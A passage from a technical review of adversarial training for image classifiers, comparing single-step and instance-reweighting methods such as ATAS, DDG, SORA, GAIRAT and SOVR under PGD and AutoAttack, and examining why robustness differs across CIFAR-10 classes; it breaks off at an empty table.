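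The difference is reversed in the last row, where the margin exceeds d_max. MMA still attacks the image to measure the margin, but it trains only on the unaltered version, whereas FAT trains on the result of the full attack. If the margin later shrinks below d_max, MMA goes back to training on the boundary image.

FAT can also use a larger radius. At 20/255 with τ = 0, it would treat the first three images almost exactly as MMA-20 does, but it would still train on an attacked version of the fourth and would lack MMA's separate loss on unaltered images.

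## Per-example strength in single-step training

FAT, IAAT, CAT and MMA all build their attacks with PGD. Single-step training replaces PGD with one large step and needs far less computation. Researchers also have another reason to vary the attack strength here, because a step that is too large for some images can destroy the whole model's robustness.

### Why one step is cheap, and how it fails

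*SORA* counts two forward and two backward passes per batch for a typical single-step method (one pair to build the attack and one to update the model) and eleven of each for standard AT with ten steps. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022) trained WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 in 8.49 hours with ten-step PGD and in 1.67 hours with FGSM-RS, which takes a single FGSM step from a random point within the radius.

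The FGSM-RS network ended with 80.21% clean accuracy and 0.00% under AutoAttack. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero, often within one epoch, while accuracy under the single-step attack jumps. In the *SORA* experiments, a network of the same type trained with FGSM-RS reached 84.12% on unaltered images, 92.10% under FGSM and 0.06% under PGD-10, so it classified FGSM images more accurately than the originals. Unlike robust overfitting, catastrophic overfitting fits the network to one kind of attack and ruins robustness on the training images too.

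It can happen because a single step of fixed size tests the model at only one distance from the image. The model can learn to keep the loss low at that distance while the loss rises closer to the image. *SORA* calls this epsilon overfitting and demonstrates it on a network trained with FGSM at 8/255. Under FGSM, the network's accuracy was 38.17% at 3/255, 91.33% at 5/255 and 58.07% at 9/255. The attack at 3/255 did the most damage, even though the smallest attack should be the easiest to resist. PGD takes smaller steps, which can find the vulnerable region, and it reduced the network's accuracy at 3/255 to 0.19%.

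A smaller step makes the collapse less likely but also weakens the training attack, which lowers robustness in runs that don't collapse. Huang and colleagues therefore looked for the images that cause the collapse, so that only those would need a smaller step.

### ATAS: a smaller step where the gradient is large

Huang and colleagues first trained ResNet-18 with FGSM-RS and sorted the CIFAR-10 training images by the average size of their gradients. They then trained a new network with a step of 14/255, large enough to cause a collapse. The loss became distorted first around the 10% of images with the largest gradients. They also trained some networks only on images with small gradients and others only on images with large ones. None of these networks collapsed at a step of 10/255, but as the step increased, those trained on large-gradient images collapsed first.

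Their method, Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step size (ATAS), keeps a running average v of each image's squared gradient size and sets the image's step α from it:

$$v_i \leftarrow \beta v_i + (1-\beta)\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\gamma}{c + \sqrt{v_i}}$$

On CIFAR-10, β is 0.5, c is 0.01 and γ/c is 16/255. An image with almost no gradient gets a step of nearly 16/255. The step is 8/255 when √v is 0.01 and 4/255 when √v is 0.03. Setting the step size this way takes almost no extra time because the attack needs the gradient anyway.

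ATAS thus sets the step size for each example but keeps the radius at 8/255 for all of them. It also starts each attack from the previous epoch's altered image, a technique taken from an earlier method called ATTA. An image with a step of 4/255 can therefore still reach the edge of the cube over several epochs. FAT and the methods with stored radii, by contrast, may never attack a difficult image that hard. ATAS needs extra memory, however, because it has to store an alteration for every training image.

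ATTA is a good baseline for ATAS because it differs only in using a fixed step. On ResNet-18, Huang and colleagues measured 45.38% accuracy under AutoAttack for ATAS and 42.51% for ATTA, with clean accuracy of 81.22% and 82.16%. On WRN-28-10, ATAS led by 1.9 points under AutoAttack at about the same clean accuracy. ATAS trailed ten-step PGD by 0.6 points on ResNet-18 and 2.6 on WRN-28-10. They also added the adaptive step to FGSM-RS on WRN-28-10, which prevented the collapse even though the average step rose from 8/255 to 10.8/255. Larger steps normally make a collapse more likely, so this is good evidence that it matters which images get them.

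The theoretical case is weaker. Huang and colleagues compare upper bounds on how slowly ATAS and ATTA converge, assuming that the loss is convex in the parameters and concave in the image, which is not true of deep networks. They conclude that the bound for ATAS is always lower, but their ratio of the two bounds has a factor of (1 − β)^(1/4) on the wrong side. Using the bounds as printed, with β = 0.5, ATAS has the lower bound only if the root-mean-square gradient size is at least 19% above the mean. Their data may well meet this condition, since a few images have very large gradients, but it isn't guaranteed.

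### DDG: a radius from the confidence ranking

Distribution-aware Dynamic Guidance (DDG), the method in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, uses the model's confidence in the correct class to decide which images get a weaker attack. One experiment split each training batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images into four groups by confidence and raised the attack radius to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training remained stable when the radius was raised for the most confident group, but became prone to collapse when it was raised for the least confident group, whose images were mostly misclassified. In a second experiment, with 32 groups of four images, lowering the radius to 4/255 for only the least confident group in each batch raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points, accuracy under PGD by 0.47 and accuracy under C&W by 0.41.

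The "error amplification" of the title comes from attacking images the model already gets wrong. If the model cannot recognise a cat from the image's content, it can still lower the loss by learning the pattern the attack adds to cat images. The paper compares this to a backdoor, a hidden cue that triggers a particular answer. A model that relies on these cues would do very well against the training attack and badly against any other, as happens in catastrophic overfitting.

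DDG sets the radius from an image's rank r in the batch:

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon_{\text{base}} + \kappa\big[\tanh(r_i - \tau_1) - \tanh(\tau_2 - r_i)\big]$$

The base radius is 8/255, κ is 2/255, τ₁ is 8 and τ₂ is 120. Rank 1 gets 4/255 and rank 128 gets 12/255. The paper says confident images get larger radii, and both experiments support that direction. But it also says it ranks images in descending order of confidence, which would give the most confident images the smallest radius. The sorting order must be a misprint, and rank 1 must be the least confident image.

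DDG assigns a radius of about 4/255 to ranks 1 to 6, about 8/255 to ranks 10 to 118, and about 12/255 to ranks 122 to 128, so the radius differs noticeably from 8/255 for only about one image in eight. Because the ranking is relative, some images in every batch get the weak attack however good the model becomes, whereas in FAT the number of weakened attacks falls as the model improves.

The label changes affect more images. DDG starts from a smoothed label ŷ. If the model misclassifies the attacked image, DDG adds γ(1 − Acc) to the correct class, where γ is the weight that smoothing leaves on the original label and Acc is the model's accuracy on the attacked batch. It also subtracts 1/L from the most probable wrong class, where L is the number of classes. For example, with ten classes and γ = 0.8, smoothing gives the correct class 0.82 and each of the others 0.02. If Acc is 0.5, the correct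 class of a misclassified image rises to 1.22 and the leading wrong class falls to −0.08, so the label is no longer a set of probabilities. With the negative entry, the loss falls as the model assigns less probability to that wrong class.

A third component penalises differences between the model's outputs before and after the attack step. Its weight is 1 for a correctly classified image with the largest attack radius and 3.83 for a misclassified one with the smallest, so the images with the weakest attacks get the most smoothing.

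### DDG's results and ablations

The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, at the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy. TDAT is the earlier single-step method that DDG builds on, and FGSM-PGK is another strong single-step method. N-FGSM is a simpler baseline that relies on random noise.

| Method | Clean | PGD-10 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 80.35 | 49.83 | 47.37 | 44.54 |
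| FGSM-PGK | 81.52 | 56.14 | 50.90 | 48.94 |
| TDAT | 82.46 | 56.36 | 49.99 | 48.06 |
| DDG | 82.67 | 60.44 | 49.86 | 48.08 |

On CIFAR-10, DDG leads TDAT by 4.1 points under PGD-10 but by only 0.02 under AutoAttack, where FGSM-PGK beats both. On CIFAR-100, DDG is 0.9 points ahead of TDAT under PGD-10 and 0.1 behind under AutoAttack. Almost all of DDG's apparent gain in robustness over TDAT therefore disappears under AutoAttack, the stronger test. At the last checkpoint on CIFAR-10, however, DDG leads TDAT by 0.8 points under AutoAttack, because TDAT loses more robustness late in training.

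In the ablation, the researchers removed one component at a time.

| Version | Clean | PGD-10 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DDG | 82.67 | 60.44 | 49.86 |
| Without varying radius | 81.70 | 59.54 | 49.58 |
| Without label changes | 80.38 | 58.21 | 50.87 |
| Without smoothing penalty | 84.32 | 58.71 | 49.08 |

The varying radius raises clean accuracy by about a point, accuracy under PGD-10 by 0.9 points and accuracy under C&W by 0.3. At the last checkpoint, its effect under PGD-10 is slightly negative. The label changes add more under PGD-10 but lower accuracy under C&W by a point, so they probably account for part of DDG's misleading lead, much as soft labels did in CAT. According to *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, the results differ because PGD pushes an image towards any wrong class while C&W finds the easiest one, but an attacker would also choose the easiest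 one.

These results provide little evidence about whether DDG prevents catastrophic overfitting at 8/255, because plain FGSM-RS didn't collapse in the same comparison either. It still had 47.66% accuracy under PGD-10 at the end of training.

### SORA and the noise baseline

ATAS and DDG both assume that some images contribute more to the collapse than others. *SORA* treats the collapse as a failure of the whole model and corrects the step for all images together. The two views are compatible, since the distortion could start around a few images and then spread.

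SORA (Second-Order Adaptive) estimates where the loss peaks along the attack direction. If the slope is s₀ at the start and s₁ after a step of α, a parabola through those slopes peaks at

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1 - s_1/s_0}$$

If a step of 8 halves the slope, the peak is at 16. If the same step takes the slope from 1 to −1, the peak is at 4 and the step has overshot it. The second slope comes from the backward pass that updates the model, so the estimate adds almost no computation. In practice, SORA replaces α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02 (about 5/255), averages the slope ratio over recent batches and caps the result at twice the radius.

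The resulting limit applies to the next batch, which contains different images. Within that batch, each colour value gets a random step between zero and the limit. SORA therefore does not set the step size per example, because every image in the batch has the same limit regardless of its own margin, gradient or confidence.

N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues proposed in 2022, varies the attack strength at random instead of adapting it to each example. It adds random noise of up to twice the radius to each colour value, takes one FGSM step of the full radius and doesn't project the result back into the cube. At a radius of 8/255, a value of 100 might become 111 after the noise and 119 after the step, or 95 and then 103. The varying distances make it harder for the model to overfit to one of them.

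Each pair of figures in the table is clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10. The network is PreActResNet-18, a close variant of ResNet-18, trained and tested at the same radius.

| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 90.63 / 61.53 | 87.25 / 41.91 | 86.89 / 12.08 | 83.89 / 8.86 |
| N-FGSM | 87.40 / 66.44 | 79.05 / 48.73 | 69.36 / 37.54 | 61.20 / 29.23 |
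| SORA | 87.85 / 66.86 | 79.90 / 48.64 | 72.18 / 37.32 | 67.66 / 27.12 |

At 8/255 and 12/255, SORA and N-FGSM are equally robust within the variation between runs. SORA's clean accuracy is 0.9 points higher at 8/255 and 2.8 points higher at 12/255. Adaptation can explain little of the gain at 8/255, because SORA's step limit stayed at the maximum after a few early batches. On CIFAR-10 at that radius, SORA is in effect another way of adding noise.

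ATAS, the only one of the three methods with per-example steps, does much worse than N-FGSM in this table, but its own paper reported better robustness. With ResNet-18 at 8/255, the *SORA* rerun of ATAS reached 87.23% clean accuracy and 38.06% under AutoAttack, while Huang and colleagues reported 81.22% and 45.38%. N-FGSM scored 43.96% in the same setting in the *SORA* tests, so ATAS is either about six points worse or about one point better, depending on which ATAS figure is right. The rerun's higher clean accuracy suggests that its training attacks were weaker, though the listed step-size settings are the same. At 12/255, the settings differ. The rerun allowed steps of up to 24/255, while Huang and colleagues used 16/255, tried nothing above 20/255 and reported about 31% under AutoAttack.

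Adaptation helps more on PathMNIST, a data set of small images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, than on CIFAR-10. With the same settings as on CIFAR-10, N-FGSM had 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack and SORA had 35.54%. Removing SORA's step-size rule lowered its accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%. Halving N-FGSM's step raised its PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST from 18.84% to 37.08% but lowered it to 39.84% on CIFAR-10. SORA's main advantage over N-FGSM is thus a step size that suits the data set without tuning. Training with ten-step PGD was still much more accurate on PathMNIST, with 50.70% under AutoAttack.

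### Averages over all classes

The DDG paper gives no results by class, and the main results for ATAS and SORA are averages over all classes. Huang and colleagues do report that every class made up between 8.98% and 10.86% of each of their gradient groups. Hard classes were therefore not concentrated in the large-gradient groups, even though gradients shrink as a model grows confident. This suggests that ATAS does not give any CIFAR-10 class much smaller steps than the others, although the measurement comes from FGSM-RS training.

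DDG ranks images directly by confidence, so it is more likely to weaken the attacks on a hard class. The effect is limited because only about seven images per batch get a radius near 4/255. A batch of 128 averages about 13 cats. Even if half of those seven images were cats, roughly three-quarters of the cats would still get a radius of about 8/255 or more.

AAER, another single-step method, scored exactly 18.64% on PathMNIST, both on unaltered images and under PGD-10, at six of the ten settings tried. *SORA* explains that these models had learned to give every image the most common class. Their overall robust accuracy was higher than that of some of the collapsed models, even though their robust accuracy was zero on eight of the nine classes.

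## Weighting examples instead, and whether the claimed gains survive stronger attacks

Adversarial training can also attack every image equally hard and vary how much each one counts in the loss. The best-known method of this kind is GAIRAT, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proposed in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020). Like FAT, it uses the number of PGD steps needed to change the model's prediction on an image. If few steps are enough, FAT weakens the attack on that image, whereas GAIRAT keeps the attack at full strength and gives the image more weight.

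### GAIRAT's weights

GAIRAT runs all K steps of PGD on an image and counts κ, the number of steps the attack needs to fool the model. κ is 0 if the model misclassifies the image before any attack, and K if the image holds out to the last step. The weight is

$$\omega = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

where λ sets how soon the weight drops. The table shows the weights for K = 10.

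| κ | Weight, λ = 0 | Weight, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.881 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.998 |
| 6 | 0.119 | 0.982 |
| 8 | 0.002 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.018 |

GAIRAT then divides each weight by the total for the batch. With λ = 0, four images with κ of 0, 4, 6 and 10 would make up 50%, 44%, 6% and 0.002% of the loss, compared with 25% each in standard AT. The model misclassifies the first image before any attack. FAT with τ = 0 would train on it unaltered, while GAIRAT attacks it with all ten steps and makes it half of the loss. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues note that it might be better to discard such an image if it is an outlier, far from the boundary, but GAIRAT does not check for outliers.

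They justify the weights first by the network's limited capacity. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 could not fit all the attacked CIFAR-10 training images within 100 epochs, although such networks easily fit unaltered ones. They argue that a network that cannot protect every image should concentrate on those near the boundary. They also attribute robust overfitting to the images that already withstand the attack, which become more numerous after the learning rate falls and outweigh the vulnerable ones. In their main experiment, the weights took effect only after 60 of 120 epochs, because κ is uninformative until the network has learned a reasonable boundary.

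κ is only a rough guide to an image's margin, however. With the step size of 0.007 in that experiment, PGD can reach the edge of the cube at the fifth step. If an image flips at the seventh step, the model misclassifies it within the radius, so it counts as a failure in any test. Yet its weight at λ = 0 is only 0.018, and training almost ignores it.

### The claimed gain

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained WRN-32-10 on CIFAR-10 five times with each method. The table gives median percentages at the best checkpoint, which they chose by accuracy under PGD-20 on the test set. PGD+ is a stronger version of PGD, with 40 steps from each of five random starts.

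| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 86.92 | 51.96 | 51.28 |
| FAT | 89.16 | 51.24 | 46.14 |
| GAIRAT | 85.75 | 57.81 | 55.61 |
| GAIRAT with early-stopped attacks | 88.59 | 56.21 | 53.50 |

GAIRAT scored 5.9 points higher than standard AT under PGD-20 and 4.3 points higher under PGD+, but its clean accuracy was 1.2 points lower. FAT nearly matched standard AT under PGD-20 but trailed it by 5.1 points under PGD+. At the last checkpoint, where standard AT had overfitted, FAT was within 0.3 points of it under both attacks. The FAT paper compared only last checkpoints, which makes FAT look better relative to standard AT.

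GAIRAT's gain already appeared to depend on the attack. Adding its weights to TRADES raised accuracy by 6.9 points under PGD-20 but by only 2.4 under PGD+. In an appendix, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report that GAIRAT's accuracy on ResNet-18 dropped to around 40% under C&W. They say that standard AT dropped to a similar level, and they blame a mismatch between the training and test attacks. In two later comparisons, however, standard AT had about 50% accuracy under C&W on networks of this size.

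The paper reports one AutoAttack result, for a variant trained with 500,000 extra images. The variant scored 59.64%, compared with 59.53% for the method it built on. It applies the weight ω to a penalty on the PGD version of an image and 1 − ω to a penalty on a C&W version. Every image has the same total penalty weight, so this result does not test GAIRAT's central idea of giving safe images less weight.

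### The logit-scaling test

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, reversed GAIRAT's lead with a small change to PGD. A network produces a score, or logit, for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. They multiplied the scores by a constant α before the conversion, but only while computing the attack. As in the earlier test by Croce and Hein, this leaves every classification the same but changes the gradient that PGD follows:

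$$\nabla_x L = \alpha \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\, \nabla_x (z_k - z_y)$$

Here z is a score, y is the correct class and p is a probability computed from the scaled scores. Each term in the sum is a direction that helps one wrong class overtake the correct one. The gradient is an average of these directions, weighted toward the more probable classes.

Suppose a four-class model gives a picture of a cat scores of 1.0 for cat, 0.8 for dog, 0.6 for deer and 0.4 for frog. Without scaling, the dog direction has 40% of the weight, deer 33% and frog 27%, so PGD pushes the image towards all three classes at once and may not reach any of them. When the scores are multiplied by α = 10, the dog direction has 87% of the weight, and PGD pushes the image mainly towards dog. Scaling can weaken the attack on a model with large differences between its scores, because a lead of 10 becomes 100, which can make the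 gradient vanish.

Hitaj and colleagues describe the effect on GAIRAT as restoring the gradient that reaches the image. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the gradient's size matters only if values round to zero. For a model whose scores are close together, the change in the gradient's direction is probably more important.

The table shows their results on WRN-32-10 at the last checkpoint, as percentages of CIFAR-10 test images.

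| Training | PGD-20 | PGD-20, α = 10 | PGD+ | PGD+, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 46.73 | 52.61 | 46.08 | 49.96 |
| FAT | 46.79 | 68.63 | 45.80 | 69.30 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 | 50.32 | 43.27 |

The lowest figure in each row is the one that matters, and by that measure GAIRAT goes from 4.2 points ahead of standard AT to 2.8 points behind. Hitaj and colleagues tried scales from 0.01 to 100 and found that ordinary PGD (α = 1) damaged standard AT and FAT the most. They took the unscaled figures from the GAIRAT paper but retrained GAIRAT for their own test, so the figures in its row come from different networks. But the ten-point drop under PGD-20 is far larger than the half-point standard deviation between GAIRAT's training runs.

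Extra PGD steps could not correct a poor direction, so the original figure had seemed more reliable than it was. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had tried up to 100 steps and concluded that the attack had converged because the figure barely fell. A poor direction may also have been the problem with CAT.

### GAIRAT and MAIL under AutoAttack

Hitaj and colleagues suspected that GAIRAT would do badly under AutoAttack, but did not run it. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues later tested GAIRAT under AutoAttack in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022), along with a similar method called MAIL (margin-aware instance reweighting learning), proposed by Liu and colleagues in 2021. MAIL bases each example's weight on the probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely wrong class, measured on the attacked image. With the settings in this test, the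 weight is 0.02 when the difference is 0.9 and 0.99 when it is zero.

The table gives their averages over three training runs of PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. PGD and C&W each use 100 steps, and SOVR is the method that Kanai and colleagues propose.

| Training | Clean | PGD | C&W | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 81.6 | 52.5 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| GAIRAT | 78.7 | 62.0 | 40.0 | 47.4 | 37.7 |
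| MAIL | 79.5 | 55.0 | 42.1 | 49.1 | 39.6 |
| MMA | 85.5 | 51.6 | 51.0 | 56.3 | 37.2 |
| SOVR | 81.9 | 50.9 | 51.5 | 57.7 | 49.4 |

GAIRAT leads standard AT by 9.5 points under PGD, but under AutoAttack it trails standard AT by 10.3 points and MAIL trails by 8.4. SPSA, which has to estimate the gradient that PGD computes exactly, is weaker than PGD against standard AT, as expected, but 14.6 points stronger against GAIRAT. This is a clear sign that PGD is following a misleading gradient on GAIRAT. Kanai and colleagues got these GAIRAT results even with λ = 3, which gives much gentler weights than the λ = 0 used in the original paper's main experiment. GAIRAT and MAIL also trailed standard AT under AutoAttack on a larger network, WRN-34-10, and on SVHN and CIFAR-100.

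MMA has nearly the same accuracy as standard AT under PGD, C&W and SPSA but is 10.8 points less robust under AutoAttack. Ding and colleagues had used SPSA to argue that misleading gradients did not cause PGD to overestimate MMA's robustness. These results make that argument much weaker, because SPSA missed a weakness that AutoAttack found.

### Two diagnoses and two repairs

Kanai and colleagues trace the weakness to the model's scores. An attack succeeds when a wrong class scores higher than the correct one, so an image is vulnerable to attack when the correct class has only a small lead, unless the scores change very slowly as the image changes. After standard AT, the CIFAR-10 training images fell into two groups, easy ones with large leads and hard ones with leads near zero. After GAIRAT or MAIL, they formed a single group near zero. On attacked training images, the average lead at the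 end of training was 3.66 for standard AT, 0.26 for GAIRAT and 0.03 for MAIL. The weights reduced the leads of the easy images without giving the hard ones large leads.

The mathematics of cross-entropy helps explain this. Kanai and colleagues analysed a simplified problem in which training moves the scores of one image directly. The correct class's lead depends on the image's weight w and the training time t only through their product, and grows like log(wt) when wt is large. Giving an image ten times the weight therefore has the same effect as training on it ten times as long, and at large wt this adds only about 2.3 to the lead. Cutting the weight almost to zero leaves the lead near zero. Heavy weighting can thus reduce the leads of easy images much more than it increases those of hard ones.

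Their repair, SOVR (switching one-vs-the-rest), replaces cross-entropy for the images with the smallest leads, 40% of each batch in the experiment above. For these images the loss is

$$L_{\text{OVR}} = -z_y + \sum_k \log(1 + e^{z_k})$$

This loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. In the simplified problem, the lead eventually becomes twice as large as with cross-entropy, whatever the weight. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with this loss on every image, the average lead was 1.87 times as large. But robust accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when only the 40% were trained with this loss, because also using it for easy images increased overfitting.

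Under AutoAttack, SOVR was more accurate than standard AT by 1.4 points on PreActResNet-18 and 1.2 points on WRN-34-10, and its clean accuracy was within 0.6 points of standard AT's. It led TRADES by only 0.6 and 0.2 points. Kanai and colleagues tuned SOVR's two settings for these tests, but on PreActResNet-18 it matched or beat standard AT at every setting they tried. Under PGD, however, SOVR ranked last in the table.

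Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, had already offered a different explanation, that an image's vulnerability depends on the attack. They compared the 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images most vulnerable to PGD with the 10,000 most vulnerable to C&W, and found that many images were in only one of the two groups. GAIRAT had given weights below 0.2 to about four-fifths of the training images. An image that PGD rarely causes the model to misclassify may still be vulnerable to another attack, but GAIRAT barely trains on it.

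This explanation is probably incomplete. When Gao and colleagues trained GAIRAT on C&W images, it still did badly against C&W, although the training and test attacks matched. They attribute this to the weight formula, which they consider suitable only for PGD. Small score leads could also explain it.

Their method, locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT), attacks each image with both PGD and C&W and weights the two altered versions separately:

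$$\omega = 2\sqrt{1 - V}$$

For the PGD version, V is the probability of the correct class. For the C&W version, it is that probability minus the highest probability of any wrong class. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on the PGD version, that version still has a weight of 0.2, thousands of times more than GAIRAT can give a safe image at λ = 0. LRAT also sets a minimum for each image's total weight. Gao and colleagues call this local reweighting because it compares versions of the same image. Vulnerable images still have a larger total weight than safe ones, but the difference is much smaller than in GAIRAT.

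On ResNet-18, LRAT scored 48.60% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.57% for standard AT and 32.57% for GAIRAT. LRAT led standard AT by 1.9 points under PGD and 0.8 under C&W, the two attacks it had trained on, but this advantage didn't carry over to AutoAttack. Leaving out the minimum weight lowered its AutoAttack score to 47.80%. LRAT thus avoids GAIRAT's loss of robustness, but it requires a second attack on every image and does no better than equal weights. Gao and colleagues also tested WRN-32-10, but those results are doubtful because GAIRAT's accuracy and its spread are exactly the same under C&W and AutoAttack.

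### Published figures beside independent tests

AutoAttack figures from different papers are comparable only if the networks and training data are similar. The AutoAttack project's list of results, as copied on the software index Ecosyste.ms, marks models trained on additional data or tested at a radius of 0.031 instead of 8/255. The radii are almost identical, so that difference hardly matters, but extra data matters a great deal. When Kanai and colleagues added a million synthetic images to standard AT and changed some other settings, AutoAttack accuracy reached 59.3% on WRN-28-10, compared with 51.9% on the larger WRN-34-10 without these changes.

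None of the models in the table below used extra data. The second column gives the robust accuracy that each method's paper reported under PGD on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255. The third gives an AutoAttack result from other researchers, and the fourth gives standard AT's result in the same test.

| Method | Authors' PGD result | Independent AutoAttack result | Standard AT, same test |
|---|---|---|---|
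| GAIRAT | 57.81 (WRN-32-10) | 41.8 (WRN-34-10) | 51.9 |
| MMA-32 | 50.20 (WRN-28-4) | 43.1 (WRN-34-10) | 51.9 |
| FAT | 46.13 (WRN-32-10) | about 46.5 (ResNet-18) | 48.5 |
| CAT | 73.38 (Wide ResNet) | none found | – |

The independent tests all retrained the methods, so differences in settings may explain part of the gaps. Results for the original FAT, MMA and GAIRAT networks on RobustBench would be a more direct check. But settings alone are unlikely to explain weaknesses as large as those of GAIRAT and MMA. Two groups found GAIRAT far behind standard AT on 18-layer networks, and Xu and colleagues found MMA much less robust than standard AT.

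GAIRAT's claim of higher robust accuracy therefore fails. In tests by Kanai and colleagues, GAIRAT and MAIL had lower clean accuracy than standard AT as well as lower robust accuracy. MMA traded robustness for clean accuracy at a poor rate. On WRN-34-10 it gained 2.2 points of clean accuracy and lost 8.8 points under AutoAttack, or four robust points for each clean point. Lowering β from 6 to 1 in TRADES lost only about two robust points for each clean point, though that was measured under PGD-20. MMA's small lead over standard AT in average accuracy across radii was measured with attacks that may have missed the same weakness.

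FAT's higher clean accuracy is well supported. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues reproduced it, with a lead of 2.2 points over standard AT in five-run medians. FAT's robustness is similar to standard AT's or slightly lower. Its AutoAttack figure comes from Pang and colleagues, who added only FAT's stopping rule to their own baseline, so a 2023 comparison of FAT with standard AT over five runs is a better guide to the size of the difference. IAAT showed a similar trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness in its original PGD tests, but there is no AutoAttack result to confirm how much robustness it keeps.

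CAT's claimed gain is the largest and the least tested. Neither Kanai and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues included CAT in their comparisons, and the C&W tests in the CAT paper had already cast doubt on its PGD figure. The gains over standard AT that have survived AutoAttack are much smaller, 1.4 points for SOVR and one point for P-SAT on a large network, both measured by the researchers who proposed the methods. SOVR attacks every image with the same strength throughout training, and P-SAT does so by the end.

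## Why standard adversarial training protects classes unequally

Standard AT treats the ten CIFAR-10 classes alike, and each has 5,000 training images, yet some classes end up far more robust than others. Most comparisons so far have used averages over all classes, which hide these differences. Whether methods that vary the attack strength reduce or increase the unevenness depends partly on its cause.

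### The first measurements

Two papers from October 2020 measured the gap. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained two PreActResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training and one with standard AT, then attacked both with PGD at 8/255. The table shows percentage accuracy on the two classes that ordinary training handled worst and the two it handled best.

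| Class | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, standard AT | Under PGD, standard AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7 | 65.2 | 17.3 |
| Dog | 90.0 | 73.1 | 33.6 |
| Ship | 96.5 | 93.6 | 59.2 |
| Automobile | 98.2 | 93.9 | 65.7 |

The accuracy gap between automobile and cat grew from 9.5 to 28.7 points on clean images, and was 48.4 points under attack. (Elsewhere the paper reports a clean accuracy for cat that is up to two points higher.) The ordinarily trained network had no gap under attack because PGD fooled it on every image. A weaker attack might have revealed one. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) uses artificial data to show that classes with similar accuracy can lie at very different distances from the decision boundary.

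Xu, Liu and colleagues found similar gaps with TRADES, with a larger network and on SVHN. On SVHN, standard adversarial training had 53.6% robust accuracy on average and 26.3% on the worst class.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10. After ordinary training, clean accuracy averaged 92.9%, and the worst class was about 9 points below that. After adversarial training, clean accuracy averaged 78.9%, and the worst class was about 30 points lower. The adversarially trained model's accuracy under attack averaged 48.8%, with the worst class more than 30 points lower. Wei and colleagues also credit a 2021 paper by Tian and colleagues, *Analysis and applications of class-wise robustness in adversarial training*, with revealing the disparity.

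Benz and colleagues then checked whether the same classes are hard for every network. They compared the patterns of class accuracy using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns have the same shape. On CIFAR-10, the similarity between ordinarily trained networks of different designs was above 0.93. Changing the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay left it above 0.97. Among five adversarially trained ImageNet networks, it was above 0.92. Since such different networks are less accurate on the same classes, the cause must lie mostly in the images.

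Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes hard classes even harder. This is true in percentage points, but less clear when error rates are compared in relative terms. In their table, the clean error rate rose by a factor of 3.1 for cat, 2.7 for dog and 3.4 for automobile, so automobile did slightly worse than cat. In the ResNet-56 experiment, the average error and the worst class's error both roughly tripled. Much of the wider gap in clean accuracy could therefore come from a general increase in errors that magnifies an existing inequality. Xu, Liu and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and use a theoretical example to look for an effect on hard classes that a lower average cannot explain.

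### Unreliable robust features

Wei and colleagues offer one explanation, that some classes lack a dependable feature that survives an attack. Their model has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and two kinds of feature:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_y \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_y \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

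The first feature is robust, because its value is always +1 or −1 and the attack is too small to reverse it. It points to the correct class with probability p, which is lower for class −1 than for class +1, so class −1 is the hard class. The other d features are non-robust. Each leans only slightly towards the correct class, by η, but together they are informative. The test attack can shift each one by 2η, which makes it lean equally far towards the wrong class.

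The classifier divides the sum of the non-robust features by w, adds the robust feature, and predicts the sign of the result. A larger w makes it rely less on the non-robust features. Wei and colleagues prove that the best w for adversarial training grows with the training radius, so they treat w as a measure of attack strength. They show in Theorem 3 that as w increases, the clean accuracy of both classes first rises and then falls, and that the hard class's accuracy starts falling at a smaller w. They show in Theorem 4 that once both are falling, the same increase in w makes the hard class lose more clean accuracy than the easy class and gain less robust accuracy.

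The table applies their formulas to an example with 25 non-robust features, η = 0.2, and a robust feature that is correct for 85% of the easy class and 70% of the hard class. The test attack has radius 0.4, and w is optimal for each training radius.

| Training radius | w | Clean, easy | Clean, hard | Attacked, easy | Attacked, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
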